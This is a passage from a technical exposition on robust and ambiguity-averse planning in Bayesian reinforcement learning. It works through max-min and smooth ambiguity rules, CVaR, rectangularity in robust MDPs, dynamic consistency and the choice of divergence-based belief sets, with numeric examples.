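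Ordinary expected utility needs a stronger form of independence, in which the third option can be anything. Suppose action 1 earns 10 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, action 2 earns the reverse, and the probability of task 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each action guarantees an expected reward of 4, so the agent is indifferent. If each is then mixed half and half with action 2, the mixture with action 1 earns 5 on average in both tasks, while action 2 mixed with itself still guarantees only 4. The stronger assumption would require the agent to remain indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that it ignores hedging. In this example, mixing in action 2 offsets action 1's low reward in task 2 but leaves action 2 itself unchanged.

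The theorem does not help a designer choose a set, because it derives the set from preferences that the person already has. A designer who draws a total variation ball around a computed belief starts with the set and derives preferences from it. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention an interpretation closer to this use, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The max-min rule is then the criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases where the prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

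### When one extreme belief decides everything

The main objection to the rule is that a single belief at the edge of the set can determine the choice, however implausible that belief is. Suppose an agent must choose between the earlier gamble, which is worth $20b - 10$ at a belief of $b$ in task A, and a safe reward of 3. Nine experts put the probability of A at 0.9, which makes the gamble worth 8, and a tenth puts it at 0.6, which makes it worth 2. A max-min agent whose set includes all ten opinions takes the safe reward because of the tenth expert. It would do the same if the other nine were certain of A, or if there were nine hundred of them.

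Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule in which every candidate belief counts. The agent gives each belief $b_i$ a weight $\mu_i$ and maximizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \phi\bigl(U(\pi, b_i)\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function. (Their version also allows for a utility function over rewards, which this one takes to be linear.) If $\phi$ is a straight line, the rule reduces to planning with the average belief. If $\phi$ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as its input grows, a low expected return under one belief hurts more than an equally large gain under another belief helps.

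A convenient choice is $\phi(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures the agent's aversion to ambiguity. With equal weights on the ten experts, the agent values the gamble as much as a certain payoff of 7.21 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 4.28 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2.77 at $\lambda = 3$. It switches to the safe action when $\lambda$ reaches about 2.3. As $\lambda$ grows, the equivalent certain payoff approaches 2, the max-min value. If each candidate belief assigns probability 1 to a single task and the weights are the nominal belief, the formula for this payoff is Hansen and Sargent's operator for doubt about the hidden state, with $\theta_2 = 1/\lambda$.

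Klibanoff and colleagues also object that the set in the max-min rule mixes up what the agent knows with how much the agent dislikes not knowing. A radius of 0.3 could reflect poor evidence or a cautious designer. In the smooth model, the weights $\mu_i$ describe the agent's information and the shape of $\phi$ describes the agent's attitude to uncertainty, so one can change either without changing the other.

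But the smooth rule needs those weights, and a designer who distrusts the nominal belief may have no better reason to trust a distribution over its alternatives. In the example, a wrong weight does moderate damage. If the dissenting expert's weight were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the switch would come at a $\lambda$ of about 4.6. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the smooth model a foundation in preferences. They also study the special case in which the decision maker thinks that data could reveal the true probabilities, as a long run of episodes would reveal how often each task occurs.

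The designer can also keep the max-min rule and shrink the set of beliefs, since the rule minimizes only over the beliefs in it. With a radius of 0.2 around 0.9, the worst belief is 0.7, so the gamble is worth at least 4 and the agent takes it.

Shrinking the set may not be enough if it still contains a task in which no policy can earn any reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that an unrestricted adversary could pick a prior under which all rewards are zero. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the objective can't distinguish between them. They therefore concentrate on regret, the difference between what the best policy for a task would earn and what the agent's policy earns in that task. Regret is zero when no policy can earn anything, so the adversary has no reason to choose such a task.

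Minimizing worst-case regret can lead to a different choice from maximizing worst-case return, even when no task is hopeless. With a belief of 0.9 and a radius of 0.3, playing safe maximizes the worst-case return. The gamble has a regret of 13 in task B, and the safe action has a regret of 7 in task A. Gambling with probability 0.35 gives an average regret of 4.55 in both tasks, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply both criteria to an agent cooperating with unfamiliar partners, treating each possible team as a separate environment. They recommend the worst-case return when performance must never fall below some level, as in surgery, and regret when the concern is doing much worse than was possible.

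### Distrusting a belief and disliking risk

An agent that fully trusts its belief may still dislike risk, meaning it gives up some average return to do better in bad tasks. For a large class of risk attitudes, such an agent behaves exactly like one that plans for the worst belief in a set.

Sharma and colleagues apply a coherent risk measure $\rho$ to the list of expected returns $V_1(\pi), \dots, V_M(\pi)$, one for each task. A risk measure condenses an uncertain payoff into one number, and a coherent one has four properties:

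- A payoff that is at least as high in every task scores at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to the payoff adds the same amount to the score.
- Multiplying the payoff by a positive number multiplies the score by it.
- The sum of two payoffs scores at least as much as the two scores added together.

Artzner and colleagues proved in 1999 that the measures with these properties are exactly those of the form

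$$\rho(V_1, \dots, V_M) = \min_{\zeta \in \mathcal{Z}} \sum_m b(m)\,\zeta(m)\, V_m,$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a closed, bounded and convex set of non-negative factors that keep the new weights summing to 1. The product $\hat b(m) = b(m)\,\zeta(m)$ is an adversarial belief, so maximizing $\rho$ is the episode-level objective with a particular ambiguity set. The resemblance to the economists' theorem goes deep. In their proof, Gilboa and Schmeidler reduce their assumptions about preferences to essentially the same four properties, and then show that any rule with those properties is a minimum over a set of distributions.

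For CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, the factors can be anything up to $1/\alpha$. The constraint is then $\hat b(m) \le b(m)/\alpha$, as in Greenberg and colleagues' reweighting.

Sharma and colleagues use a nominal belief of (0.6, 0.4) in a small bandit problem. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the caps are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The first cap has no effect because no probability can exceed 1, and the second keeps the probability of task 1 at 0.2 or more. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, so its worst-case expected reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2. We can check this without an adversary by averaging the reward over the worst half of the cases. That half contains all the task 2 cases, with probability 0.4, and enough task 1 cases to make up the remaining 0.1, so the average is (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10)/0.5 = 2.

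Here the set of beliefs equals a total variation set of radius 0.4. At a belief of (0.9, 0.1), the same $\alpha$ lets the probability of task 1 fall only to 0.8, so the radius is 0.1. A CVaR agent that reapplies the rule to its current belief therefore becomes less cautious as it grows confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

Sharma and colleagues argue that robustness should apply to the belief because the agent is always in one particular task, so any belief that spreads its probability is in some sense incorrect. They treat uncertainty as error, though a belief of 0.6 may be exactly what the evidence supports. Still, risk aversion and distrust of the belief lead to the same policy, so a designer who doesn't know what radius to use can instead ask how large a fraction of bad cases the policy should prepare for.

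### Risk in the total return

The criterion of Sharma and colleagues averages out luck within each task before it looks for the worst case. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total return of an episode, so that bad luck counts as well as a bad task. They prove that this is equivalent to letting the adversary change both the prior and the transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies the prior probability of task $m$ by $\delta(m)$ and the probability of each transition in it by $\xi_m$ (a factor here, unrelated to the radius $\xi$), the constraint is

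$$\delta(m)\; \xi_m(s_0, a_0, s_1) \cdots \xi_m(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every task and every possible path of $H$ steps. The altered probabilities must still sum to 1. The adversary has one budget for the whole path, and whatever it uses on the prior leaves less for the transitions.

Suppose the doctor treats a single attack with drug A, with a belief of 0.4 in "responder" and $\alpha = 0.5$. If CVaR applies to the expected return per type, the adversary makes the patient a non-responder for certain, and the value is 0.3. If it applies to the total return, the worst half of the cases are exactly the failures, and the value is 0. The adversary gets this second result by making failure certain for both types. For each type, the factor by which it multiplies the probability of failure, times the factor by which it multiplies the prior, can be at most $1/\alpha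 = 2$. For a responder, the probability of failure rises from 0.2 to 1, a factor of 5, so the prior factor can be at most 0.4. For a non-responder, it rises by a factor of 1/0.7, so the prior factor can be at most 1.4. With both prior factors at their maximum, the new prior is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "responder" and 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 for "non-responder", which sum to 1.

The two criteria can therefore differ on which choice is safe. Drug B, which works half the time for everyone, scores 0.5 when CVaR applies to the return per type, so the doctor prefers it to A. When CVaR applies to the total return, B scores 0, the same as A, and the doctor is indifferent. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that ignoring luck within a task is natural when the policy will run many times, because good and bad luck then average out. An agent with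 only one chance at a dangerous task has more reason to use the total return.

Rigter and colleagues test their criterion in a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and bets up to 10 at each of six stages, without knowing its probability of winning. Under its prior, the odds are probably in its favor. An agent that maximizes the average ends with 59.4 on average, but its worst 20% of episodes average 17.1 and its worst 3% average 0. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the overall average falls to 46.8 and the average of the worst 20% rises to 20.1. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the agent hardly bets and ends with about 10 almost every time. In a route-planning problem, $\alpha = 0.2$ raises the average of the worst 20% from 21.5 to 27.8 and lowers the overall average from 50.2 to 38.3. Because these experiments draw each episode's task from the agent's own prior, they measure protection against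 bad cases under a correct belief and do not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

### The least favourable belief

In the max-min objective, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary picks the belief. If the agent could see the belief first, it would earn the Bayes-optimal value $V^*(\hat b) = \max_\pi U(\pi, \hat b)$, and the adversary would pick the belief that makes this as small as possible. Seeing the belief first can only help the agent, so

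$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{B}} U(\pi, \hat b) \;\le\; \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{B}} \max_{\pi} U(\pi, \hat b) = \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{B}} V^*(\hat b).$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal when the tasks, states and actions are finite in number and the episode has a fixed length. There are then finitely many deterministic policies $d$, each of which gives one definite action for every history. A randomized policy is equivalent to drawing one of these at the start, with some probabilities $\sigma(d)$, and following it. Its expected return is

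$$U(\sigma, \hat b) = \sum_m \sum_d \hat b(m)\,\sigma(d)\,V_m(d),$$

which is linear in $\sigma$ when $\hat b$ is fixed and linear in $\hat b$ when $\sigma$ is fixed. The possible $\sigma$ form a closed, bounded and convex set. If $\mathcal{B}$ is one too, as a total variation set is, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of the two choices makes no difference. The same proof works for beliefs over task groups, with $V_z$ in place of $V_m$.

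So the robust value equals the optimal value at the least favourable belief, which is the belief in the set with the lowest optimal value. Villin and colleagues stress that the robust policy earns at least this much under every other belief in the set. A policy that is optimal for one chosen prior has no such guarantee.

Suppose again that action 1 gives a reward of 10 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, and action 2 gives the reverse. The nominal probability of task 1 is 0.6 and $\xi = 0.2$, so the adversary can choose any probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

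| Policy | Expected return at 0.6 | Worst belief in the set | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Action 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Each action with probability ½ | 5 | All equal | 5 |

If $q$ is the probability of task 1, an agent that knows $q$ earns the larger of $10q$ and $10(1-q)$. The minimum is 5, at $q = 0.5$. The even mixture guarantees 5, so 0.5 is the least favourable belief and the mixture is the robust policy. The greedy choice at the nominal belief is action 1, which earns 1 more than the mixture if 0.6 is correct and 1 less if 0.4 is correct.

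Both conditions of the theorem matter here. Without randomization, the best guarantee is 4, although the optimal value is at least 5 throughout the set. Now suppose the set is not convex, because two studies disagree and the correct probability must be exactly 0.4 or 0.8. An agent that knew which study was right would earn at least 6, but an agent that has to choose before finding out can still guarantee only 5.

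Finding the least favourable belief is not enough to find the robust policy. At $q = 0.5$, both actions and all their mixtures earn 5, and for any fixed belief some deterministic policy is optimal. A planner that solves the problem at 0.5 may therefore choose action 1, which guarantees only 4. The robust policy must be optimal at the least favourable belief, and no other belief available to the adversary can reduce what it earns.

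A graph of expected return against $q$ shows when this requires randomizing. Each fixed policy is a straight line, and $V^*$ is the upper edge of all the lines. In the example, the edge has a kink at 0.5, where a rising line and a falling line meet, and only a mixture of the two is flat. With a radius below 0.1, the set does not reach the kink. At $\xi = 0.05$, the least favourable belief is 0.55, where action 1 is the only best choice, and it guarantees 5.5. The greedy and robust policies are then the same. In the earlier gamble, the safe action is already a flat line, so the max-min agent never needs to randomize.

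The equality also depends on the performance measure. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it holds for regret against an oracle that knows the task, but generally fails for regret against one that knows only the belief. An agent that sees the belief first can match the second oracle, so its regret is zero. In the example, an agent that has to choose first minimizes its worst-case regret by taking action 1 with probability 0.75, and that regret is still 1.5.

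The guarantee of 5 also requires that the belief not depend on the outcome of the randomization. If the adversary could choose the belief after seeing the coin toss, it would choose 0.4 after action 1 and 0.8 after action 2, and the mixture would average only 3. In practice, the correct belief is a fixed unknown number, so this requirement holds. But an agent that reconsiders after the toss can abandon its plan. If the toss selects action 2, the agent's expected return could be as low as 2, so the max-min rule would favor tossing again.

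## Letting the worst case change at every step

Dynamic programming works backwards from the last decision, so it needs each situation to have a value that doesn't depend on what the agent does in other situations. An adversary that picks one belief for the whole episode violates this requirement, because the most harmful belief depends on the entire policy. The worst belief for the last step alone may be harmless over the whole episode.

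Suppose task A and task B each have probability 0.5, and the episode has two steps. The first step gives a reward of 1 only in A, and the second gives a reward of 1 only in B. The agent gets no evidence about the task and learns its rewards only at the end, so its belief stays at 0.5. An episode-level adversary cannot lower the expected total, which is $q + (1-q) = 1$ for any probability $q$ it gives A. A planner that works backwards with a radius of $\xi = 0.2$ computes a total of 0.6, because the worst belief for the second step gives B a probability of 0.3 and the worst belief for the first step gives A a probability of 0.3.

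The backward calculation adds two minima that occur at different beliefs, and in general

$$\min_{\hat b} f_1(\hat b) + \min_{\hat b} f_2(\hat b) \;\le\; \min_{\hat b}\,\bigl[f_1(\hat b) + f_2(\hat b)\bigr].$$

The figure of 0.6 is correct for a per-step adversary, which may pick a new belief at every step, but not for an episode-level adversary. Switching to the per-step adversary makes dynamic programming valid again, but it also changes the problem being solved.

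### The GDR-MDP equation

The switch rests on rectangularity. In a robust MDP, as Grand-Clément explains, a set of transition models is s-rectangular if one can take any two models from it, use the first at some states and the second at the rest, and still have a model in the set. A hidden task does not allow such mixing, because one unknown governs the transitions at every state. Xu and colleagues assume a version for beliefs, which they call b-rectangularity. Every nominal belief $b$ has its own ambiguity set $\mathcal{C}_b$, and the adversary chooses from each set independently of the others. They adopt it because finding an optimal policy is intractable for general sets. The optimal value then satisfies

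$$V(b,s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{C}_b} \sum_z \hat b(z) \sum_m \mu_z(m) \sum_a \pi(a) \Bigl[ R_m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s,a)\, V(b', s') \Bigr].$$

The bracket contains the expected reward of action $a$ in task $m$ plus the discounted value of what follows. The equation averages this quantity over actions using the probabilities $\pi(a)$, over the tasks in each group using the fixed weights $\mu_z(m)$, and over the groups using the adversary's belief $\hat b$. So $\hat b$ affects both the expected reward and the chance of reaching each next state. The next belief $b'$ comes from the ordinary Bayesian update of the nominal belief, using the agent's possibly inaccurate likelihoods, and does not depend on $\hat b$. At the next step the adversary picks a new belief from the set around $b'$, and its earlier choice has no further effect. The adversary responds to the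 action probabilities and not to the action drawn, so the agent can still gain by randomizing.

In the printed operator, Xu and colleagues write $s$ in two places where the next state $s'$ belongs. If the formula were taken literally, the future value would not depend on the agent's action, so the agent would maximize only its immediate reward. This is only a misprint, because their algorithm updates the belief with the new state.

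Consider applying the equation to the gamble from earlier sections, which pays 10 in task A and −10 in task B. The safe action pays 3. After one signal for A, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to task A, and it can see one more signal before it chooses. It thinks signals are 90% accurate, and the radius is 0.3. In every row below, the agent gambles after a second signal for A and takes the safe action after a signal for B.

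| Adversary | Chance of a signal for A | Belief in A that values the gamble afterwards | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.988 | 8.54 |
| Episode-level | 0.58 | 0.931 | 6.26 |
| Per-step | 0.58 | 0.688 | 3.44 |

Both adversaries start by lowering the belief to 0.6. After a signal for A, the episode-level adversary can only update 0.6 by Bayes' rule, which gives 0.931. The per-step adversary instead takes the nominal belief, now 0.988, and lowers it by 0.3 again, to 0.688. Choosing at once is worth 3 against either adversary, so the second signal is worth 3.26 to an agent that plans for the episode-level adversary but only 0.44 to one that plans for the per-step adversary.

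### What convergence guarantees

Value iteration starts with a guess at $V$, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, and takes the result as the next guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ at every belief and state. For fixed action probabilities and a fixed $\hat b$, the reward terms are identical and the future terms are averages that differ by at most $d$, which the discount factor reduces to $\gamma d$. Minimizing over $\hat b$ cannot widen the gap, because two functions that are never more than $\gamma d$ apart have minima at most $\gamma d$ apart. The same holds for the maximum over $\pi$. If $\mathcal{L}$ denotes one round of the calculation, then

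$$\|\mathcal{L}U - \mathcal{L}V\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|U - V\|_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest difference at any belief and state. An operator with this property is a $\gamma$-contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one bounded function satisfies the equation, and value iteration converges to it from any bounded starting guess. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 100.

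The theorem assumes exact calculation over a continuum of beliefs, so it does not cover the neural networks that Xu and colleagues train. It also does not show that the equation describes the right problem. Grand-Clément notes that a robust Bellman operator can be defined for any compact set of transition models, rectangular or not, and that it is always a contraction. The operator's fixed point equals the true robust value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular. In the two-step example, the backward calculation gives 0.6 even if the designer intended the episode-level adversary, for which the answer is 1.

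Xu and colleagues' two main theorems assume different adversaries. In the convergence theorem, $\hat b$ can change at every step, while the theorem that compares group-level with task-level sets applies a single $\hat b$ to the return of the whole episode.

### Planning for a task that changes

Suppose the agent in the two-step example can take a sure 0.4 at either step instead of the uncertain reward. A per-step planner compares 0.4 with the worst-case reward of 0.3 at each step, takes the sure reward both times, and earns 0.8. Declining both times would have earned it exactly 1 in either task. The agent gives up 0.2 to guard against an episode that is in task B at the first step and task A at the second, which cannot happen.

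The underestimate can grow with the length of the episode. If the task that gives the reward alternates over 100 steps, the total is 50 in either task, but it is 30 when the worst case is chosen separately at each step. Grand-Clément gives a similar example with two states and no choice of actions. The agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One transition model always leads to the first state, and the other to the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in the first state, the return is 10 if the first model holds throughout and 9 if the second does. Even the worst fixed mixture of the two gives about 5. An adversary that alternates between the models makes the agent move at every step and earn nothing.

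Rectangularity barely lowers the worst-case value when the same task is the worse one at every step. In the migraine example, non-responders are the worse case at both attacks. With a radius of 0.05, the doctor's adaptive plan yields 1.02 expected successes against either adversary. The per-step adversary is slightly weaker because a set of fixed radius around the updated belief need not contain every belief that the original priors can lead to. After a success with drug A, it can lower the belief from 0.64 only to 0.59, whereas the episode-level adversary's prior of 0.35 leads to 0.589.

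An agent gains nothing by learning from the past if an adversary can choose any model from one fixed rectangular set at every step. In the GDR-MDP, the set changes with the nominal belief, so learning can still help unless the radius is so large that the adversary can always choose the worst group.

### Errors that persist

Real belief errors do not behave like fresh perturbations either. In the example with the second signal, suppose that signals are only 60% accurate. The correct belief after the first signal is then 0.6, and waiting is worth 3.44. The episode-level figure of 6.26 is far too high because that adversary perturbs the starting belief but keeps the signal accuracy fixed at 90%. The agent overrates the second signal just as it overrated the first, and the per-step adversary's second perturbation happens to offset this second error.

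The close match with the per-step figure is a coincidence, because the true chance of a signal for A is 0.52 and the adversary cannot bring it below 0.58. A guarantee requires that the $P_m$, $R_m$ and $\mu_z$ in the equation are right and that the correct belief stays inside the ambiguity set at every step. The adversary could then have picked the correct belief at the last step, so the policy earns at least the calculated value there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step in turn, back to the start. The transition probabilities can be right while the belief update is wrong if, for example, a designer plans in an accurate simulator for an agent with a poor inference module. If $P_m$ uses 60% accuracy and only the update uses 90%, the equation gives waiting a value of 3.39, just below the true 3.44.

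The second condition can fail because the equation never corrects the nominal update. In an earlier example, wrong likelihoods led an agent towards the wrong task, and after 20 signals its belief in A was 0.003 when the correct belief was 0.835. With a radius of 0.3, the adversary can raise that belief only to 0.303, which is still far too low. A per-step set can therefore miss an error that grows steadily in one direction, even while it allows for reversals that never occur.

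### A plan that the agent would abandon

The episode-level objective has its own weakness, which appears when the agent reconsiders its plan. Suppose the agent's prior probability of task A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and it will see one signal that it knows to be 80% accurate. It can then either bet on the task the signal names, winning 10 if the signal is right and losing 10 if it is wrong, or take a guaranteed 3. Following the signal earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average in either task, and therefore under every prior in the set, so the agent plans to follow it.

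Now the agent receives the signal for A. The natural way to revise a set of priors is prior-by-prior updating, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps all the results. A prior of 0.2 becomes 0.5 and a prior of 0.8 becomes 0.941, so the new set runs from 0.5 to 0.941. The bet has an expected payoff of 0 at 0.5, so the max-min rule now favors the safe 3. If the agent receives the signal for B, it gives up the bet for the same reason. The agent therefore gets 3 in either task, although its original plan would have averaged 6.

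Before the signal arrived, a prior that made one bet look bad made the other look good. Afterwards only one bet remains, and nothing offsets its worst case. Preferences that avoid such reversals are dynamically consistent. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, worked out what dynamic consistency requires under the max-min rule. They apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach to a person's preferences at every date and add a condition linking the dates. If two plans are the same today, and tomorrow the person will find the first at least as good as the second whatever happens, then the person must find it at least as good today. They prove that such preferences correspond to a rectangular set of priors with prior-by-prior updating. A set is rectangular in their sense if combining one prior's probabilities for the next observation with other priors' probabilities for everything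 after it always gives a prior in the set. The value at each date is then a minimum over one-step-ahead probabilities, as in a robust Bellman equation. Xu and colleagues also mention that rectangularity removes time inconsistency.

In the betting example, consistency greatly reduces the agent's average reward. Making the set rectangular requires adding the case in which A has probability 0.5 after either signal. This combines what a prior of 0.2 implies after a signal for A with what a prior of 0.8 implies after a signal for B. The signal then carries no information, although the agent knows that it is 80% accurate. Following the signal is therefore worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent plans from the start to take the safe 3. It keeps to this plan but gives up an average of 3 in every task. The larger set makes more sense for an agent that doubts the accuracy of its signals as well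 as its prior.

The agent can keep the 6 by committing to its first plan. If a designer fixes the policy before deployment, the agent is committed automatically because it never recalculates the worst case. An agent that solves a new max-min problem at every step can abandon that plan and lose the 6.

Prior-by-prior updating also differs from the GDR-MDP's moving set. After three signals for A, updating every prior between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a range from 0.941 to 0.996. A set of radius 0.3 around the nominal belief, now 0.985, still includes beliefs as low as 0.685. The updated set narrows here because the agent treats its likelihoods as exact. Surprising evidence can widen the updated set. If the priors run from 0.9 to 0.99, two signals for B spread them over a range from 0.36 to 0.86.

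The same conflict arises with conditional value at risk. Suppose two fair coins each pay 1 for heads, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The worst half of the possible totals averages 0.5. If the agent instead applies the rule separately at each toss, each coin is worth 0, and so is the total. The score now depends on when the agent learns each result, even though the distribution of the total is the same. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general conditions, the plain average and the worst possible outcome are the only coherent measures that avoid this dependence and remain consistent over time. The exponential penalty that Hansen and Sargent use also avoids it, but it is not coherent, because doubling every payoff does not double the score.

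### Sets that are not rectangular

Grand-Clément shows that when transitions are uncertain and rectangularity does not hold, an optimal policy still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for every distribution over starting states. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. The proof uses a problem in which the agent has no choices and earns a reward only at its starting state, so the adversary tries to delay its return to that state for as long as possible. The adversary can achieve the lowest conceivable return only if some route visits every state once before coming back to the start, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

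With a set of beliefs over a short list of tasks, the worst belief for a fixed policy is easier to find, because it follows directly from the policy's return in each task. Finding the best policy is still hard, as in any latent MDP.

Researchers have recently looked for sets that link different states but remain manageable. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total size of the adversary's changes. Each such set is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total among states and actions. They use this structure to build the first algorithms for evaluating a policy against a non-rectangular set, which clearly outperform brute-force search. By analogy, if the adversary in the two-step example could shift a total of 0.2 over both steps, the worst case would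 be 0.8, between the 0.6 of the per-step adversary and the 1 of the episode-level adversary.

Another family, the r-rectangular sets, assumes that the transition probabilities for every state and action mix the same few unknown distributions with known weights. The adversary picks each distribution independently. The original papers on these sets reported efficient algorithms, but Grand-Clément showed in 2026 that efficiency depends on the rewards. The set is equivalent to a rectangular one for planning if the rewards do not depend on the next state. Otherwise, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with one unknown distribution. When the agent's belief over tasks may be wrong, the distributions are known and the weights are not, so these results do not carry over directly.

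A third approach limits how often the adversary may act. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the adversary can depart from the nominal probabilities only a fixed number of times per episode. With one departure allowed, the two-step example is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The planner can use dynamic programming if it adds the number of departures so far to the state. In the more general k-rectangular sets, the transition probabilities revealed so far can leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for the rest of the episode, so the enlarged problem has at most $k$ times as many states. Both models assume that the agent sees which probabilities the adversary has chosen, not just the resulting state. That assumption is hard to meet for belief errors, because an agent that could see how far its belief was from the correct one would correct it.

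## Choosing the ambiguity set and its size

An agent cannot observe the error in its own belief, so the designer must decide in advance which wrong beliefs the agent should plan for. That requires choosing a measure of distance between beliefs, the largest distance to allow, and whether the ambiguity set contains beliefs about individual tasks or about groups of tasks. The choice of measure matters because sets built with different measures can be identical after one signal but differ widely after two, as in the two-task example.

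### How sets respond to growing confidence

Many common sets limit a divergence between the adversary's belief $\hat b$ and the nominal belief $b$, of the form

$$\sum_m b(m)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\hat b(m)}{b(m)}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. Total variation uses $\phi(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $t \log t$, and the χ² divergence uses $t^2 - 1$, which makes the sum $\sum_m \hat b(m)^2/b(m) - 1$. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, points out that CVaR also comes from a divergence, though not a smooth one. Its $\phi$ is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond, which gives the familiar limit $\hat b(m) \le b(m)/\alpha$.

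The agent in the two-task example thinks its signals are 90% accurate when they are only 60% accurate. The table gives the smallest set of each kind that contains the correct belief. For CVaR, a smaller $\alpha$ means a larger set.

| Signals for A | Agent's belief in A | Correct belief | Total variation $\xi$ | KL | χ² | CVaR $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
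| 2 | 0.988 | 0.692 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 7.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.771 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 37.7 | 0.006 |

The KL, χ² and CVaR sets depend heavily on the ratio $\hat b(m)/b(m)$. After one signal, the adversary has to multiply the agent's probability for task B by 4 to reach the correct value. After two signals, that probability has dropped to 0.012, and the adversary has to multiply it by 25.

Kuhn and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ grows faster than linearly, the worst-case probability of an event depends only on its nominal probability. For a task with nominal probability $p$, a χ² set of size $\kappa$ allows at most $p + \sqrt{\kappa p(1-p)}$, a CVaR set allows at most $p/\alpha$, and a total variation set allows at most $p + \xi$ (all capped at 1). Suppose the designer fits the size of each set to the error after one signal and keeps that size. After two signals, the correct probability of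 task B is 0.308. Only the total variation set, which allows up to 0.312, still permits this value. The χ² set allows up to 0.122 and the CVaR set up to 0.049.

A χ² adversary lowers the average return by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ standard deviations, as long as this requires no negative probabilities. At a belief of 0.9, the gamble's return has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 across tasks, so with $\kappa = 1$ the gamble is worth 2. At a belief of 0.988, the standard deviation is only 2.2 and the gamble is worth 7.6.

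A χ² set of fixed size shrinks as the agent's belief becomes more confident, which can be what a designer wants. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) puts such a set around a racing car's belief about its opponent's driving style. As the car identifies the opponent, the robust cost of a plan approaches the ordinary expected cost, and the car can drive more aggressively. But like the CVaR set, the χ² set shrinks even when the confidence is unjustified. Suppose the signals in the two-task example are only 55% accurate, less than the agent assumes. After two signals for A, the correct belief in A is 0.60 and the gamble is worth 2, less than the safe 3. A χ² set of size 1 still lets the agent gamble. Preventing the gamble would take a χ² set of size about 9.5 or a total variation set of radius 0.34.

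Dividing by $\hat b$ instead of $b$ in the χ² formula removes most of this effect. The required sizes are then 0.38, 0.41 and 0.29 after one, two and three signals. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) lists both versions, so readers may need to check which one "χ²" refers to in a given paper.

A set based on ratios suits a different error, a wrong prior combined with correct likelihoods. If the earlier agent with 60% accurate signals starts with a prior of 0.9 on A instead of 0.5, its odds on A are always nine times too high. The correct probability of B is then never more than nine times the agent's, so a CVaR set with $\alpha = 1/9$ contains the correct belief at every step. A total variation set needs a radius of 0.5, because after three more signals for B than for A, the agent's belief in A is 0.73 and the correct belief is 0.23. That radius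 is far too large later on, when both beliefs are close to zero. The CVaR set is also larger than necessary, but mainly at the start, when it includes every belief in A from 0.1 upwards.

### Tasks with zero probability

A task with zero nominal probability stays at zero in Sharma and colleagues' formulation, in KL sets and in χ² sets that divide by $b$. This is a problem if the agent can rule out a task by mistake. Suppose the agent's model assigns zero probability to some sensor reading in task B, and a faulty sensor produces that reading. Bayes' rule then sets the probability of B to zero for the rest of the episode, and no CVaR set can raise it, however small its $\alpha$. A total variation set of radius 0.3 still allows B a probability of up to 0.3.

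Bayraksan and Love, whose classification Rahimian and Mehrotra describe, say that the worst case "pops" a scenario when it gives positive probability to one that had none, and "suppresses" a scenario when it gives zero probability to one that had some. Total variation can do both. KL cannot pop a scenario, and it can suppress the better tasks only when the set is large enough to include certainty about the worst ones. Otherwise, its adversary multiplies each task's weight by an exponential function of the return, which is never zero. Melo similarly notes that CVaR sets can produce a worst-case prior that leaves out some states, whereas KL sets cannot.

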